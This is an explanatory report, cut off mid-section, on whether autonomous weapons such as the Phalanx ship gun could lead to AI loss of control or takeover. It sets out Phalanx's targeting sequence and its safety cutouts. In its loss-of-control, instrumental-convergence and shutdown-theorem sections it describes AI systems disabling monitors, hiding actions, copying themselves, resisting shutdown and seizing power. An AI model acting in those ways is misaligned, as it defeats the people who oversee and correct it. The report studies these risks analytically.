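# Whether near-term autonomous weapons could pose loss-of-control or takeover risks

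## What counts as an autonomous weapon, loss of control and a takeover

An autonomous weapon is one that selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has switched it on. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades. The most familiar kind is the close-in weapon system, an automatic gun or missile mount on a warship that shoots at incoming missiles, aircraft and boats at short range, where a crew may have only seconds to react. Phalanx, an American gun of this type, is the main example below.

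Debate about autonomous weapons long centred on the laws of war, but more recently it has drawn in people who worry about AI itself. Some fear that a weapon that already fires by its own program might one day act against its own side. Others worry more about general-purpose AI (models, such as large language models, that can do many tasks without being built for each one) and what happens if armies connect it to weapons. These arguments are hard to compare because "autonomous", "loss of control" and "takeover" each have several meanings, and the same claim can be plainly true or far-fetched depending on which is meant.

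### Autonomous weapons

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". To "engage" a target here means to attack it. The definition in the 2023 text, which DefenseScoop (2023) reproduced, also covers weapons that operators can override. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the revision changed "human operator" to "operator", but the directive still defines an operator as a person, so the change makes little difference.

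The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, uses almost the same test. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a person activates the weapon, and its sensors then measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, shape, speed, weight or a radar signal. The weapon applies force when the readings match a stored "target profile". The user therefore chooses a type of target and where the weapon will wait for it, but does not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when.

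That mechanism does not require AI. The ICRC counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, alongside close-in weapon systems and certain loitering munitions (drones that circle over an area until they find a target to dive on). The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that the American directive excludes mines. The ICRC excludes weapons that only steer themselves or lock on to a target a person has already chosen, and software that only advises a human decision-maker.

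Military writers sort the human role into three arrangements:

- With a human *in the loop*, the weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that a person has selected. The Pentagon calls this semi-autonomous, and it includes "fire and forget" missiles that find their own way to a target someone else picked.
- With a human *on the loop*, the weapon selects and attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. This is human supervision.
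- With a human *out of the loop*, nobody approves the attack or stands ready to halt it.

The Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the US Congress, notes that these categories depend on the operator's role, not the weapon's sophistication. A ship's gun in automatic mode, in which its own program initiates firing, belongs in the middle category, supervised weapons. The Department of Defense's 2012 directive allowed supervised weapons to defend crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they did not select people as targets.

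The same hardware can operate under different levels of human control. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, the defence company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still approve each attack. The drone could apparently do more than its users let it do. Forces in Libya used the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, against convoys and retreating fighters. Some analysts think it attacked with no data link to an operator, which would make it fully autonomous, but the manufacturer rejects that description. Whether a weapon is autonomous therefore depends partly on orders and settings, which outsiders often cannot see.

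The American definition may also change. On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, though the department does not appear to have published a new text. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that the definition should cover the software that commands drones and missiles as well as the weapons themselves. If a program merges sensor feeds, picks the target and sends a drone, the lethal choice happens in the program. That seems logically right, and it matters for what follows because general-purpose AI fits more naturally in command software than in a gun mount.

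### What a scale of autonomy measures

In 1978, long before the directive, the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a finer scale than "in, on or out". They were studying remotely operated undersea vehicles, and their scale has ten steps for dividing a decision between a person and a computer. In its later, standard wording, the person does everything at step 1. The computer offers a full set of options at step 2, a short list at step 3 and a single suggestion at step 4. At step 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at step 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. At steps 7 to 9 it acts first and then reports to the person, always at step 7, only on request at step 8, and only when its program calls for a report at step 9. At step 10 the computer decides and acts without regard to the person.

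Phalanx is at about step 5 in manual mode, where the machine recommends and an operator fires. In automatic mode, it is at step 6 or 7, depending on whether the crew has time to veto.

However, a single number for a whole machine doesn't show which of its tasks are automated. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens split the work into four stages that a designer can automate to different degrees: sensing, analysis, decision and action. The split suits weapons well because an attack is also a series of steps. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2021) lists these as acquiring, tracking and identifying possible targets, prioritizing them, timing the shot and guiding the munition to the target. The Altius, used as its maker's chief executive described, would score high on sensing, analysis and action and low on decision. Targeting software that ranks objects on a map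 and leaves the rest to staff officers scores high on analysis and near zero on action.

Both schemes classify machines by who makes the decisions, not by how many kinds of thing the machine can do. A household thermostat senses, analyses, decides and acts without anyone's approval, but all it can do is switch the heating. An old-fashioned landmine arguably reaches step 10, well above a language model that drafts a plan and waits for approval, though nobody would call the mine more capable.

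So the argument needs a second axis, breadth of ability. Narrow automation, at the low end, performs one fixed task using set rules or a trained component, however fast or independent the machine is. General agency, at the high end, is the ability to pursue goals across many kinds of situations by modelling the world, planning and choosing new means. Four machines show how widely a machine's positions on the two axes can differ.

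| Machine | Independence from the operator | Breadth of ability |
|---|---|---|
| Landmine | Complete once laid; nobody approves the explosion or can call it off | One response to one trigger |
| Phalanx in automatic mode | High; the program fires while a crew watches and can stop it | One task: tracking and shooting at threats close to the ship |
| Loitering munition | Varies; some models need approval for each attack, others need none after launch | One mission, with some flying, searching and recognising along the way |
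| AI agent (a general-purpose AI with tools and a goal) | Whatever its operator grants, from approval of every step to none | Wide: writing software, searching, corresponding, planning, changing its approach when a step fails |

Loitering munitions vary the most. Just Security cites the Israeli Harpy, which has been able to find and destroy radar transmitters by itself since the early 1990s, a narrow task. The V2U, a Russian drone that appeared in Ukraine in February 2025, reportedly uses AI to recognise and attack targets without a radio link. It would therefore recognise more kinds of target than the Harpy, though it still has a single mission.

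CSIS treats the V2U as the closest system to full autonomy, but says that no one has yet fielded a fully autonomous weapon, meaning one that receives a goal and works out the route, the target and the method of attack. The same paper elsewhere calls the V2U "fully autonomous", so even specialists use the term inconsistently. CSIS includes some breadth in its idea of autonomy, while the Pentagon's definition includes none, so two people can agree on every fact about a drone and still disagree on whether it is autonomous.

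An operator can change a weapon's independence with a switch, but not its breadth. When a crew moves Phalanx from manual to automatic, the gun is allowed to fire on its own but gains no new ability. Most worries about takeover concern a machine that is high in both independence and breadth and has access to force. None of the three weapons in the table is high in both, and the AI agent has no weapon unless someone gives it one.

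### Three things people call loss of control

A gun firing at the wrong aircraft is an *unintended engagement*, an attack that the weapon's operators did not want, whatever its cause. Preventing such events was a main purpose of the 2012 directive. The causes it listed, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists at the time, include human error, malfunctions, coding mistakes, poor communications and enemy hacking. None of them involves a machine with aims of its own. The harm may be permanent, but the crew can normally stop firing and regain control of the gun.

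*Nominal supervision* is an ongoing condition in which a person at the console has the authority to stop the weapon but lacks the time, the information or the habit of questioning the system to use that authority. The ICRC reports that almost all autonomous weapons have a human operator who supervises them in real time and can intervene. The operator's presence does not establish how often they would notice a mistake soon enough to intervene.

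AI researchers usually use *loss of control* in a larger sense, to mean that advanced AI systems come to operate outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it. This report uses the term in that sense throughout. The definition closely follows the International AI Safety Report, an international scientific assessment, which describes general-purpose systems that "operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) presents that wording alongside the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The European wording covers losses of control whether or not people have a clear way to regain it. A brief failure of the off switch could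 therefore meet the European definition, but it would not meet the stricter one if someone could still cut the power.

Other definitions are much broader. Barrett and colleagues draw on a school of safety engineering in which control is lost whenever a system leaves its safe limits, and by that standard every unintended engagement is a loss of control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to "set plausibly attainable goals" and reliably achieve them, and concludes that AI far below superintelligence can already reduce people's control. On either definition, autonomous weapons could cause loss of control without being very intelligent. The stricter sense is more useful here because it doesn't settle the question by definition.

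Still, Chin and colleagues usefully point out that control comes in degrees and always belongs to someone at some level. For example, if a ship's gun fires at a friendly aircraft, the captain has lost control of one engagement, but the navy still controls the ship.

Loss of control in the strict sense can be active or passive. In *active* loss of control, the AI system behaves in ways that undermine the people overseeing it, for instance by disabling a monitor, hiding what it is doing or copying itself beyond their reach. In *passive* loss of control, people stop exercising meaningful oversight, perhaps because the system is too fast to follow, or has been right so often that checking it feels like a waste of time. The active kind requires a system that can in some way take account of its overseers and act against them, while the passive kind requires only a system useful enough that people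 stop checking it. Passive loss of control might occur if supervision were nominal across a whole command system and no remaining staff could do the work by hand. One inattentive gunner would not be enough, since a colleague can take over the console.

### Takeover

A takeover is the seizure of decisive power over a state, or over humanity, by an AI system or by people using one. The power is decisive if the people who lose out cannot undo the seizure by ordinary means such as a vote, a court order or a counterattack. One account of disempowerment that Chin and colleagues review distinguishes AI systems that actively exercise power over people from those that only damage people's ability to get what they need, and from those that come to decide humanity's future in people's place. An armed takeover is most naturally an example of the first, domination.

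Loss of control and takeover can each happen without the other. Officers who stage a coup with obedient drones have carried out a takeover even though no AI has escaped human control, and the drones' obedience is what makes them dangerous. If an AI agent copies itself to rented servers, pays for them itself, and nobody can find and stop every copy, humans have lost control of it, but it has not taken power. Many AI safety researchers are alarmed by a scenario that combines the two, in which a *misaligned* system, one that pursues aims its developers or operators did not intend, escapes human control and then uses force or the threat of force to prevent humans from regaining it.

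There are four views on whether near-term autonomous weapons could lead to loss of control or a takeover. Some people argue that a weapon such as Phalanx is narrow automation and cannot become a general agent, however fast or independently it fires. Others see the real danger in accidents, where weapons with no aims of their own kill the wrong people or set off fighting that nobody chose. A third group argues that connecting general-purpose AI to weapons and command systems would make a takeover easier, whether by a misaligned system or by the people who direct an obedient one. A fourth group thinks an armed takeover is unlikely, or that attention to it distracts from more probable harms.

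## How a close-in weapon system detects, selects and fires

Phalanx is a gun system that forms the last layer of a ship's defences, firing at whatever gets past the ship's longer-range missiles. NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, traces it to navies' alarm about anti-ship missiles after Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with Soviet-designed Styx missiles in October 1967. Until then, fleets had mostly prepared to shoot down piloted aircraft. The U.S. Navy tried a prototype at sea in 1973 and installed the first production guns on the aircraft carrier Coral Sea in 1980.

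The mount carries a six-barrelled 20 mm cannon, a drum of 1,550 rounds, a computer, motors, and two radar antennas under a dome. It can find and shoot a target without data from the ship's other radars.

### One engagement, step by step

Suppose the gun is switched on, in automatic mode and fully loaded, and a missile comes in low over the water.

The search antenna turns 90 times a minute, so it sweeps each direction every two-thirds of a second. It sends out radio pulses, and the delay before an echo returns gives the distance to an object. The direction of the antenna gives the object's bearing. According to NavWeaps, the radar picks up the missile at about 10 nautical miles (18.5 km). The program then starts a track, a running record of the object's position, speed and heading.

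To evaluate threats, the program then compares the track with stored rules and gives the object a priority if it meets them. The program can handle up to six threats at a time.

The tracking radar takes over from the search radar at about 5 miles (8 km). The search radar covers the whole horizon but is too imprecise to aim a gun. The tracking radar measures one target's position far more precisely, but its narrow beam covers little else, so the mount needs both.

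Published sources disagree about the range at which the gun opens fire. NavWeaps gives about 2 miles, newspaper reports from the 1980s give roughly one mile, and the Federation of American Scientists page *MK 15 Phalanx Close-In Weapons System (CIWS)* lists the range as classified. Two kilometres is a reasonable working figure. NavWeaps puts the effective range of one older type of round at about 1,490 metres. If the gun fired at a missile 2 km away and approaching at 300 metres a second, the missile would cover some 400 metres before the first rounds reached it, close to the edge of that effective range.

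The gun then corrects its own aim, a technique called closed-loop spotting. An ordinary gun fires at the target's predicted position, so a small error in the prediction means a miss. The Phalanx radar tracks both the missile and the outgoing rounds, and the program measures the gap between them and moves the barrels to close it, much as a person with a garden hose watches where the water lands and shifts the nozzle. According to NavWeaps, the third round is usually on target. If so, the initial aim is the reason, because the third round leaves the barrel about three hundredths of a second after the first, before the radar can measure a miss. The correction helps the hundreds of rounds that follow.

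Those rounds are solid metal with no explosive. They either set off the missile's warhead or damage its body so badly that the air rushing past tears it apart. The program counts the target as killed if it vanishes from the radar, or if its speed and direction change abruptly as it breaks up. The gun then turns to the next threat or stops firing, and the system keeps searching.

### The tests a contact must pass

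The stored rules matter most for the question of whether such a gun could turn on its own side, and official publications say little about them. The Navy's public fact file and Mellen (2000), in *Fire Controlman, Volume 2*, a Navy training manual, state only that the system evaluates targets. NavWeaps, which is not an official source, describes three tests:

- The contact must be getting closer. The program discards anything moving away from the ship.
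- It must be able to hit the ship. If it is not heading straight in, the program works out from its heading and speed whether it could still turn and strike.
- Its speed must fall between a minimum and a maximum, which the operator can adjust.

All three tests concern motion, so they don't establish what the object is or who owns it. Phalanx doesn't read friend-or-foe signals, the coded radio replies that friendly aircraft send to identify themselves, so a friendly jet flying fast towards the ship could pass every test. Together, the tests form a crude version of what the ICRC calls a "target profile".

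Other equipment on the ship can fill part of this gap. Mellen describes a separate self-defence system that combines data from several radars with friend-or-foe replies before it assigns weapons, including Phalanx. According to FAS, one later version of Phalanx lets the ship's command system control the gun's sensors, mode and rules of use. Friend-or-foe data can then affect whether the gun fires, though only through the crew or another computer. The link also lets software outside the mount change how the gun behaves. General-purpose AI seems more likely to affect a Phalanx through this link than through a change arising inside the gun's own program.

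### Modes, panels and the override

The crew runs the gun from a remote panel in the combat information center, the room where sailors follow the radar picture and direct the ship's weapons. A second panel near the gun is used mainly for checks. Mellen explains that in manual mode, the sequence above stops at a "recommend fire" indication until an operator fires. A manual override lets the operator break off an engagement. The gun also has a stand-by setting in which it does not engage targets.

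Human control also varies with the kind of target. The Block 1B version, which entered service in 1999, added an infrared camera for use against small boats, helicopters and slow aircraft. An earlier U.S. Navy fact file says that Phalanx engages missiles and aircraft automatically but describes the camera system for these other threats as "man-in-the-loop". *Last line of defense*, from the manufacturer RTX, likewise says that control stations let operators see and identify a target before the gun engages it. Operators have time to do this when the target is as slow as a speedboat.

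Leaving the decision to fire to people also carries risk. In May 1987 an Iraqi fighter hit the American frigate Stark with two Exocet missiles, killing 37 sailors. The ship never fired a weapon. The Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says* reported the captain's explanation that the crew normally kept Phalanx in manual because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile. An industry source questioned that explanation in the Los Angeles Times' *Stark’s Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning*. Other sources told the paper that in manual the radar still tracks and should sound an alarm, which the captain said never came. According to the investigation report that the U.S. Navy (2018) later released, the gun was still in stand-by and the sailor assigned to operate it had left the room on personal business, which would explain the silence more simply.

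### Why nobody approves each shot

A missile flying at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, gives the crew very little time. Some anti-ship missiles fly at least twice the speed of sound, which leaves less than half as long.

| Stage | Distance from ship | Time left at 300 m/s | Time left at about 680 m/s (twice the speed of sound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search radar picks up the missile | 18.5 km | 62 seconds | 27 seconds |
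| Tracking radar takes over | 8 km | 27 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Gun opens fire | 2 km | 7 seconds | 3 seconds |

For the slower missile, about 55 seconds pass between detection and the first shot. This is consistent with Mellen's statement that a ship has less than a minute to engage an anti-ship missile after detecting it. The table assumes the radar detects the missile at full range. Bad weather, or a crew that switches the gun on late, would reduce every figure.

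A person cannot decide separately whether to fire each round. The U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021) gives a rate of 4,500 rounds a minute against missiles and aircraft, or 75 a second. A person needs around a fifth of a second just to press a button when a light comes on, and the gun would fire about 15 rounds in that time.

A decision for each *target* is more realistic, and manual mode exists for it. An alert operator watching one slow missile has about 20 seconds between the handover to the tracking radar and the moment to open fire. That may be enough to check with a colleague and get ready. But if the operator hesitates for three seconds when the missile is 2 km away, it will close to 1,100 metres, leaving less than four seconds to destroy it. A missile flying at twice the speed of sound would already have hit. Several missiles at once leave less time for each decision. The second Exocet struck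 the Stark 30 seconds after the first, and an attacker could easily space missiles more closely. *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025), written for the Navy, describes the guns as built for automated responses "that exceed human reaction times".

People therefore make most of the important decisions before a missile appears. They choose whether to switch the gun on, which mode to use and what speed limits to set. They also have little time to override the gun once it fires. A supervisor who takes two seconds to react when it fires on the wrong aircraft will stop it after 150 rounds, which may well be too late to save the aircraft.

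### What the gun needs from its crew

At 75 rounds a second, the gun empties a full drum in about 21 seconds. If it fired continuously from 2 km until the missile arrived, it would use roughly 500 rounds, so one drum would cover three such engagements. FAS lists settings for continuous fire and for bursts of 60 or 100 rounds, which make the drum last longer. When the drum is empty, sailors have to reload it, which took 10 to 30 minutes on the earliest version. Later versions use a loading cart that the crew fills in advance.

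The mount also depends on the ship for power and cooling. General Dynamics' *Phalanx Close-In Weapon System* (2024) lists a three-phase, 440-volt supply, from which the mount draws 18 kilowatts while searching and 70 while tracking, and 20 gallons (about 76 litres) of seawater a minute for cooling. NavWeaps also lists a signal giving the ship's heading. Electricity runs the radars, turns the mount and sets off the rounds' electric primers, so cutting the power should stop the gun whatever its program is doing.

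Phalanx also breaks down fairly often. *An Analysis of Critical Material Failures of the Close-in-Weapons-System* (Arca, Carroll and Hughes, 2019) found that the guns on 67 American destroyers were available on 86% of days over two years. The parts that caused the most trouble included the thermal imager, a circuit card and the air-driven motor that turns the barrels. Phalanx depends on people to supply these parts, so although it can fight for a few seconds without human help, it cannot keep working for long.

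### Firing cutouts

A gun that swings quickly through a wide arc could easily shoot its own ship. NavWeaps says software and mechanical stops prevent Phalanx from firing into the ship's structure, but gives no detail. Navy training texts on other shipboard guns explain how such protection usually works.

A *limit stop* restricts where the gun can point by cutting the drive that moves the mount as it nears a forbidden zone. A *firing cutout* lets the gun move freely but interrupts firing whenever the barrel points at or near the ship's own structure. *Firing Equipment (General)* describes a mechanical version in which the gun's sideways movement rotates a shaped metal plate, called a cam, and its up-and-down movement positions a small follower on the cam's surface. The low parts of the cam correspond to safe directions. When the follower climbs onto a raised part, the firing circuit opens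 and no current reaches the round.

A working mechanical cutout opens the firing circuit when the gun points at the ship, whether the cause is a sailor's mistake, a software fault or a malicious command. If a program selected the ship's own bridge as its target, the gun might turn to face it, but the cutout would keep it from firing. Software stops offer less assurance, because whoever can change the software may be able to remove them. Phalanx's protection therefore depends heavily on which of its stops are mechanical and which are software.

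Each cam has to match the position of its gun on a particular ship. Under the procedure in the older textbook *Naval Ordnance and Gunnery, Volume 2, Fire Control*, sailors look through a sight inside the barrel and turn the gun step by step, recording the lowest safe angle in each direction. They transfer the outline to a blank plate, which a shipyard cuts. To test the finished cam, they unload the gun, connect a voltmeter to the firing circuit and move the barrel in and out of the danger zones. The meter should show voltage only in the safe directions. In the later procedure in *System Alignment*, a naval laboratory computes the outline, and crews check the cams before each firing.

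The margins must also allow for delay. The textbook requires 8 degrees of clearance for one rapid-firing 40 mm gun because the gun keeps firing briefly after the cutout acts. The problem could be worse for Phalanx, which can turn at 115 degrees a second, or about a degree and a half between rounds.

Cutouts have failed, and both Navy texts report that ships have fired into their own superstructures. Both attribute every case to crew error, either badly cut or misaligned cams or neglected maintenance. The textbook's rules for cams do not protect people standing in the gun's blast area, loose equipment that the crew could have moved, or rigging and antennas. The textbook adds that in wartime "these hazards must be accepted".

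A cutout doesn't protect anything beyond the ship. It depends only on the angle of the barrel, not on what lies further along the line of fire. In 1991, rounds from an American frigate's Phalanx hit the battleship Missouri, about three miles away. NavWeaps gives a maximum range of 5,500 metres for the same older round, nearly four times its effective range, so a round that misses can travel far past its target. The US Army's land version of the gun uses rounds that destroy themselves in flight, to keep live ammunition from landing on friendly areas. Cutouts also can't stop wreckage from hitting the ship when a missile or target drone breaks up close to it, as happened to the frigate Antrim during an exercise in 1983.

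### Goalkeeper and image recognition

The Dutch Goalkeeper, from the same period as Phalanx, works in much the same way. Its search radar can follow up to 18 targets, and its program chooses the most urgent, engages it and moves on to the next. This appears to contradict the U.S. Navy's claim that Phalanx is the only deployed close-in weapon that performs the whole sequence by itself. Goalkeeper fires larger rounds than Phalanx, 30 mm, at 70 a second and carries 1,190 of them, enough for 17 seconds of firing. Against a missile flying at twice the speed of sound, it reportedly needs 5.5 seconds from automatic detection to kill. It would open fire when the missile was 1,500 metres away and finish at 300 metres, so it would shoot for less than two seconds.

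Unlike Phalanx, Goalkeeper can read friend-or-foe signals and use them to rule out friendly aircraft, so Phalanx's inability to do this is a design choice. But the signals offer limited protection, because a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder sends no reply.

Neither gun needs machine learning for the sequence described here. Phalanx Block 1B has an automatic video tracker, which keeps an object in the camera's view and measures its direction but does not identify it. A trained image classifier could do that. This is a program that learns from many labelled pictures to sort new ones, for example into drones and birds. In a close-in gun, the classifier's output would probably serve as one more test alongside distance, heading and speed. It could keep the gun from wasting ammunition on birds or firing at a friendly helicopter on a threatening heading.

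An image classifier would also bring a new kind of error. An engineer can say in advance which friendly aircraft would pass the three motion tests, but would find it much harder to predict which unfamiliar images the classifier will get wrong. The classifier would still only identify the object in the picture, and the rest of the program would determine whether to fire, in whichever mode the crew had chosen.

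## The view that a narrow weapon cannot become a general agent

A Phalanx gun can fire at the wrong aircraft, but to turn against its own ship it would have to pursue a goal the crew opposed and find a way to achieve it despite them. According to the first of the four views, a machine can do that only if it has certain components, which someone has to build or train. Phalanx has almost none of them, and letting it run faster, longer or with less supervision doesn't add any.

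People who hold this view can accept that the Phalanx gun is dangerous. If badly set, it could kill a friendly aircrew within seconds. They claim only that such an event would come from a fault or a wrong setting, and that no number of faults would turn the gun into a machine that makes plans.

### What general agency requires

Definitions of agency differ, but a machine that worked against its operators would plausibly need five things:

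- Goals that apply outside one task. Phalanx has a single test of success, the destruction of its target, and its program has no way to express another. Chin and colleagues separate whatever sets a goal from the system that achieves it, and they note that a thermostat sets no goals of its own. Neither does Phalanx, since the Navy set its goal.
- A model of the world that includes the operators and the machine itself. The program holds the position, speed and heading of nearby objects and the direction of its own barrels. Nothing in the published descriptions suggests that it represents the sailor at the panel or the cable that brings its power.
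- Planning. The program ranks threats and predicts where a missile will be a moment later, but it doesn't compare courses of action several steps ahead.
- Learning, or at least flexible reasoning. The gun corrects its aim during a burst, always by the same rule.
- Actions beyond a single output. Phalanx can turn, fire and pass radar data to the ship's other systems. It can't write a message, copy its program or order more ammunition.

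The model of the world is the least clear-cut item. As *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out, researchers use "world model" for many different things, and control engineers have long used models that predict the effects of actions. A world model doesn't have to cover everything. By that standard Phalanx has a small one, and the important question is how much it leaves out.

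Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a result that makes this more precise. They treat an agent as anything that takes a goal and a history of events and returns an action. Goals can form chains (reach A, then B, then C), and the number of links is the depth, *n*. Suppose that for every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. Then anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can work out how its surroundings behave. The method is to offer it either-or goals and see which branch it goes for, since a competent agent picks the likelier one. If *P* is the true probability that some action leads from one state to another, the estimate will be off by at most

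√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If an outcome has an even chance (*P* = 0.5) and the agent does at least 90% as well as possible, the error is at most 0.24 at a depth of 11 and 0.07 at a depth of 101. An agent that is good at long chains of goals must therefore have learned a model of how its surroundings work, whatever its design. At a depth of 1 the formula gives no limit, and Richens and colleagues proved that an agent that only has to get the next step right can do so perfectly without such a model.

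Their proof assumes that the agent can observe everything relevant, which is never true at sea. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to settings the agent can only partly observe and to less general agents.

The theorem implies that a machine with no usable model of crews, switches and power supplies can't be reliably good at a wide range of multi-step goals that involve them, which supports the narrow-weapon view. Phalanx can still be excellent at shooting down missiles, because that requires modeling only a few moving objects over a few seconds.

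### High autonomy and little else

Phalanx can be compared with other machines using the scale in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025), which grades AI agents from 0 to 5 on four dimensions. Autonomy is the ability to act without outside direction. Efficacy combines how much the agent can change its surroundings with how much those surroundings matter, so an agent in a simulation scores lower than one in the physical world. Goal complexity ranges from one simple goal, to goals the agent must break into many parts, to goals it generates for itself. Generality is the range of tasks it can do.

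They didn't grade a weapon, but their scales fit Phalanx fairly well. The first row below is this report's grading of Phalanx on those scales, and the other rows are their own grades.

| Machine | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx in automatic mode | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
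| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, a language model from 2024 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

Some of Phalanx's grades are debatable. In automatic mode it fits autonomy grade 4, which is for a system that can do all its tasks alone in certain circumstances while someone keeps oversight. But it also fits grade 1, which is for a system that automates a single task. The scale comes from self-driving cars, and its low grades reflect how many tasks a system automates as well as how independently it works. Since AlphaGo gets a 3 while playing only one game, 4 seems the fairer grade for the gun. Its efficacy grade could also be higher than 3, because nobody can undo the destruction of an aircraft.

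The gun's efficacy, though, comes from its cannon rather than from a sophisticated program. A thermostat's control loop would also become more efficacious if it were connected to a weapon. High autonomy is also easy to achieve. A control loop measures something, compares it with a set value and acts on the difference, which is simple enough to repeat for years with nobody present.

A machine needs extra abilities to score well on goal complexity and generality, unlike on the other dimensions. Phalanx scores on both at the lowest grade a working agent can have.

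One might even doubt that a narrow weapon is an agent at all. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their way of acting if their actions affected the world differently. Its example is a mouse that heads right because the cheese is usually there. If the cheese were usually on the left, and the mouse had had a chance to learn this, it would head left, so it counts as an agent. A thermostat doesn't count, because if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch the cooler on whenever the room got cold, making the room colder.

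Phalanx is slightly harder to classify than a thermostat because it adjusts to the effects of its own fire. If the rounds drift left, the program moves the barrels right. If a technician reversed the wiring, so that a command to turn right moved the barrels left, the correction would push the rounds further from the missile, and the program would keep issuing the same command unless a fault check stopped the gun. Phalanx fails the test because it adjusts its aim by a fixed rule.

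Kenton and colleagues add that a thermostat and its designers together count as an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if it had to control a cooler instead of a heater. Likewise, if Phalanx's rounds didn't work against a new missile, the Navy and its contractors would change the gun. The people and organisations around the weapon provide the flexibility, which is one reason to watch what they add to it.

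### Why a goal can be a reason to resist shutdown

The best-known argument that machines will resist human control rests on the *instrumental convergence thesis*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that a few intermediate aims, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. *Institutional AI* (2026) gives the extreme case of a system whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi. It would have a reason to acquire unlimited resources and remove threats, because more resources would let it calculate more digits.

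*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) splits Bostrom's thesis into two claims. The first is that certain things, such as staying in operation, would raise the chance of achieving many different goals. The second is that many intelligent agents would pursue those things. Only the first is true of Phalanx or a smoke alarm. Phalanx can't shoot down missiles when it is off, and it can shoot down more of them with more ammunition, but neither device has any process that would make it pursue something because it would help.

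A theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, described in Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), shows what that process would have to contain. It concerns an agent with a shutdown button that someone may press. The agent can leave the button alone, try to stop the press, or try to press the button itself. Suppose the chance of shutdown is 50% if the agent leaves the button alone and 10% if it tries to stop the press. If it values finishing its task at 1 and being shut down at 0, leaving the button alone has an expected value of 0.5 and trying to stop the press has an expected value of 0.9. Thornley proved that, under six assumptions about its preferences and choices, an agent will reliably try to stop the press if it prefers the outcome it predicts when the button stays unpressed.

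Two of those assumptions matter most here. The agent must predict what it would do, and get, after each available action, and it must care only about what follows, not about whether it has tampered with the button. So the theorem applies to a system that represents its own shutdown, can predict what would happen with and without it, and has some action that affects whether it is shut down. Phalanx has none of these abilities. When a sailor switches it to stand-by, the gun stops engaging targets, and the program never compares that future with another one.

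Planning alone would not be enough either. AlphaGo plans many moves ahead, better than any human player, but its model contains only the board, so it can't plan around a power switch.

A fixed rule can still produce something that looks like self-defence. If a Phalanx gun in automatic mode were firing wildly and the Navy sent a fast jet to destroy it, the gun would probably fire at the jet because of its speed and threatening course. It would also fire at the same jet on the same approach if the jet had come to resupply it.

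The argument isn't settled even for machines that can predict and plan. Thorstad points out that money would help with many of a person's goals, yet most people wouldn't rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. An AI agent might likewise have several goals, some of which conflict with grabbing power. Getting from instrumental convergence to a takeover requires showing that agents would pursue power to the point of disempowering humanity. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds at least some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but doubts that it helps much in predicting what an agent will do unless we already know the agent's goals or the agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. These disputes are about general agents and don't arise for Phalanx.

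### Could agency emerge from complexity?

One objection to this view is that large language models developed many of their abilities as they grew, without anyone programming them in. Perhaps a complicated enough weapon could also develop abilities its makers did not expect.

The precedent is real, but size wasn't the only cause. Richens and colleagues suggest that a system trained to do well on a variety of tasks has to learn how its surroundings work, and that this knowledge then helps with tasks it never practised. The training tasks can be quite simple. In their experiment, agents in a small artificial world with 20 states and 5 possible actions failed completely at some goals, yet the researchers could recover a fairly accurate model of that world from the agents' choices. So a developer could plausibly train a system for modest purposes and end up with one that has broader knowledge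 than intended.

But all of this requires a learning process, varied multi-step tasks and enough computing capacity to store what the system learns. A program of fixed rules doesn't learn. Adding rules makes it harder to understand and more likely to contain mistakes, some of which may be lethal, but doesn't lead the program to develop a model of its crew.

For a Phalanx to acquire agency this way, its makers would have to replace its rules with a trained system, which they couldn't do unknowingly. They might well miss some of what the system had learned, but it would have learned only about the world it trained in. A controller trained on simulated missile attacks would have no opportunity to learn about off switches unless the simulation included them.

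### Could a learned part develop aims of its own?

This objection is stronger because machine-learned components are coming to ship defence. In June 2026 the US Navy's aviation command presented topics for new counter-drone work, including machine learning to detect, track and classify drones automatically (NAVAIR, 2026).

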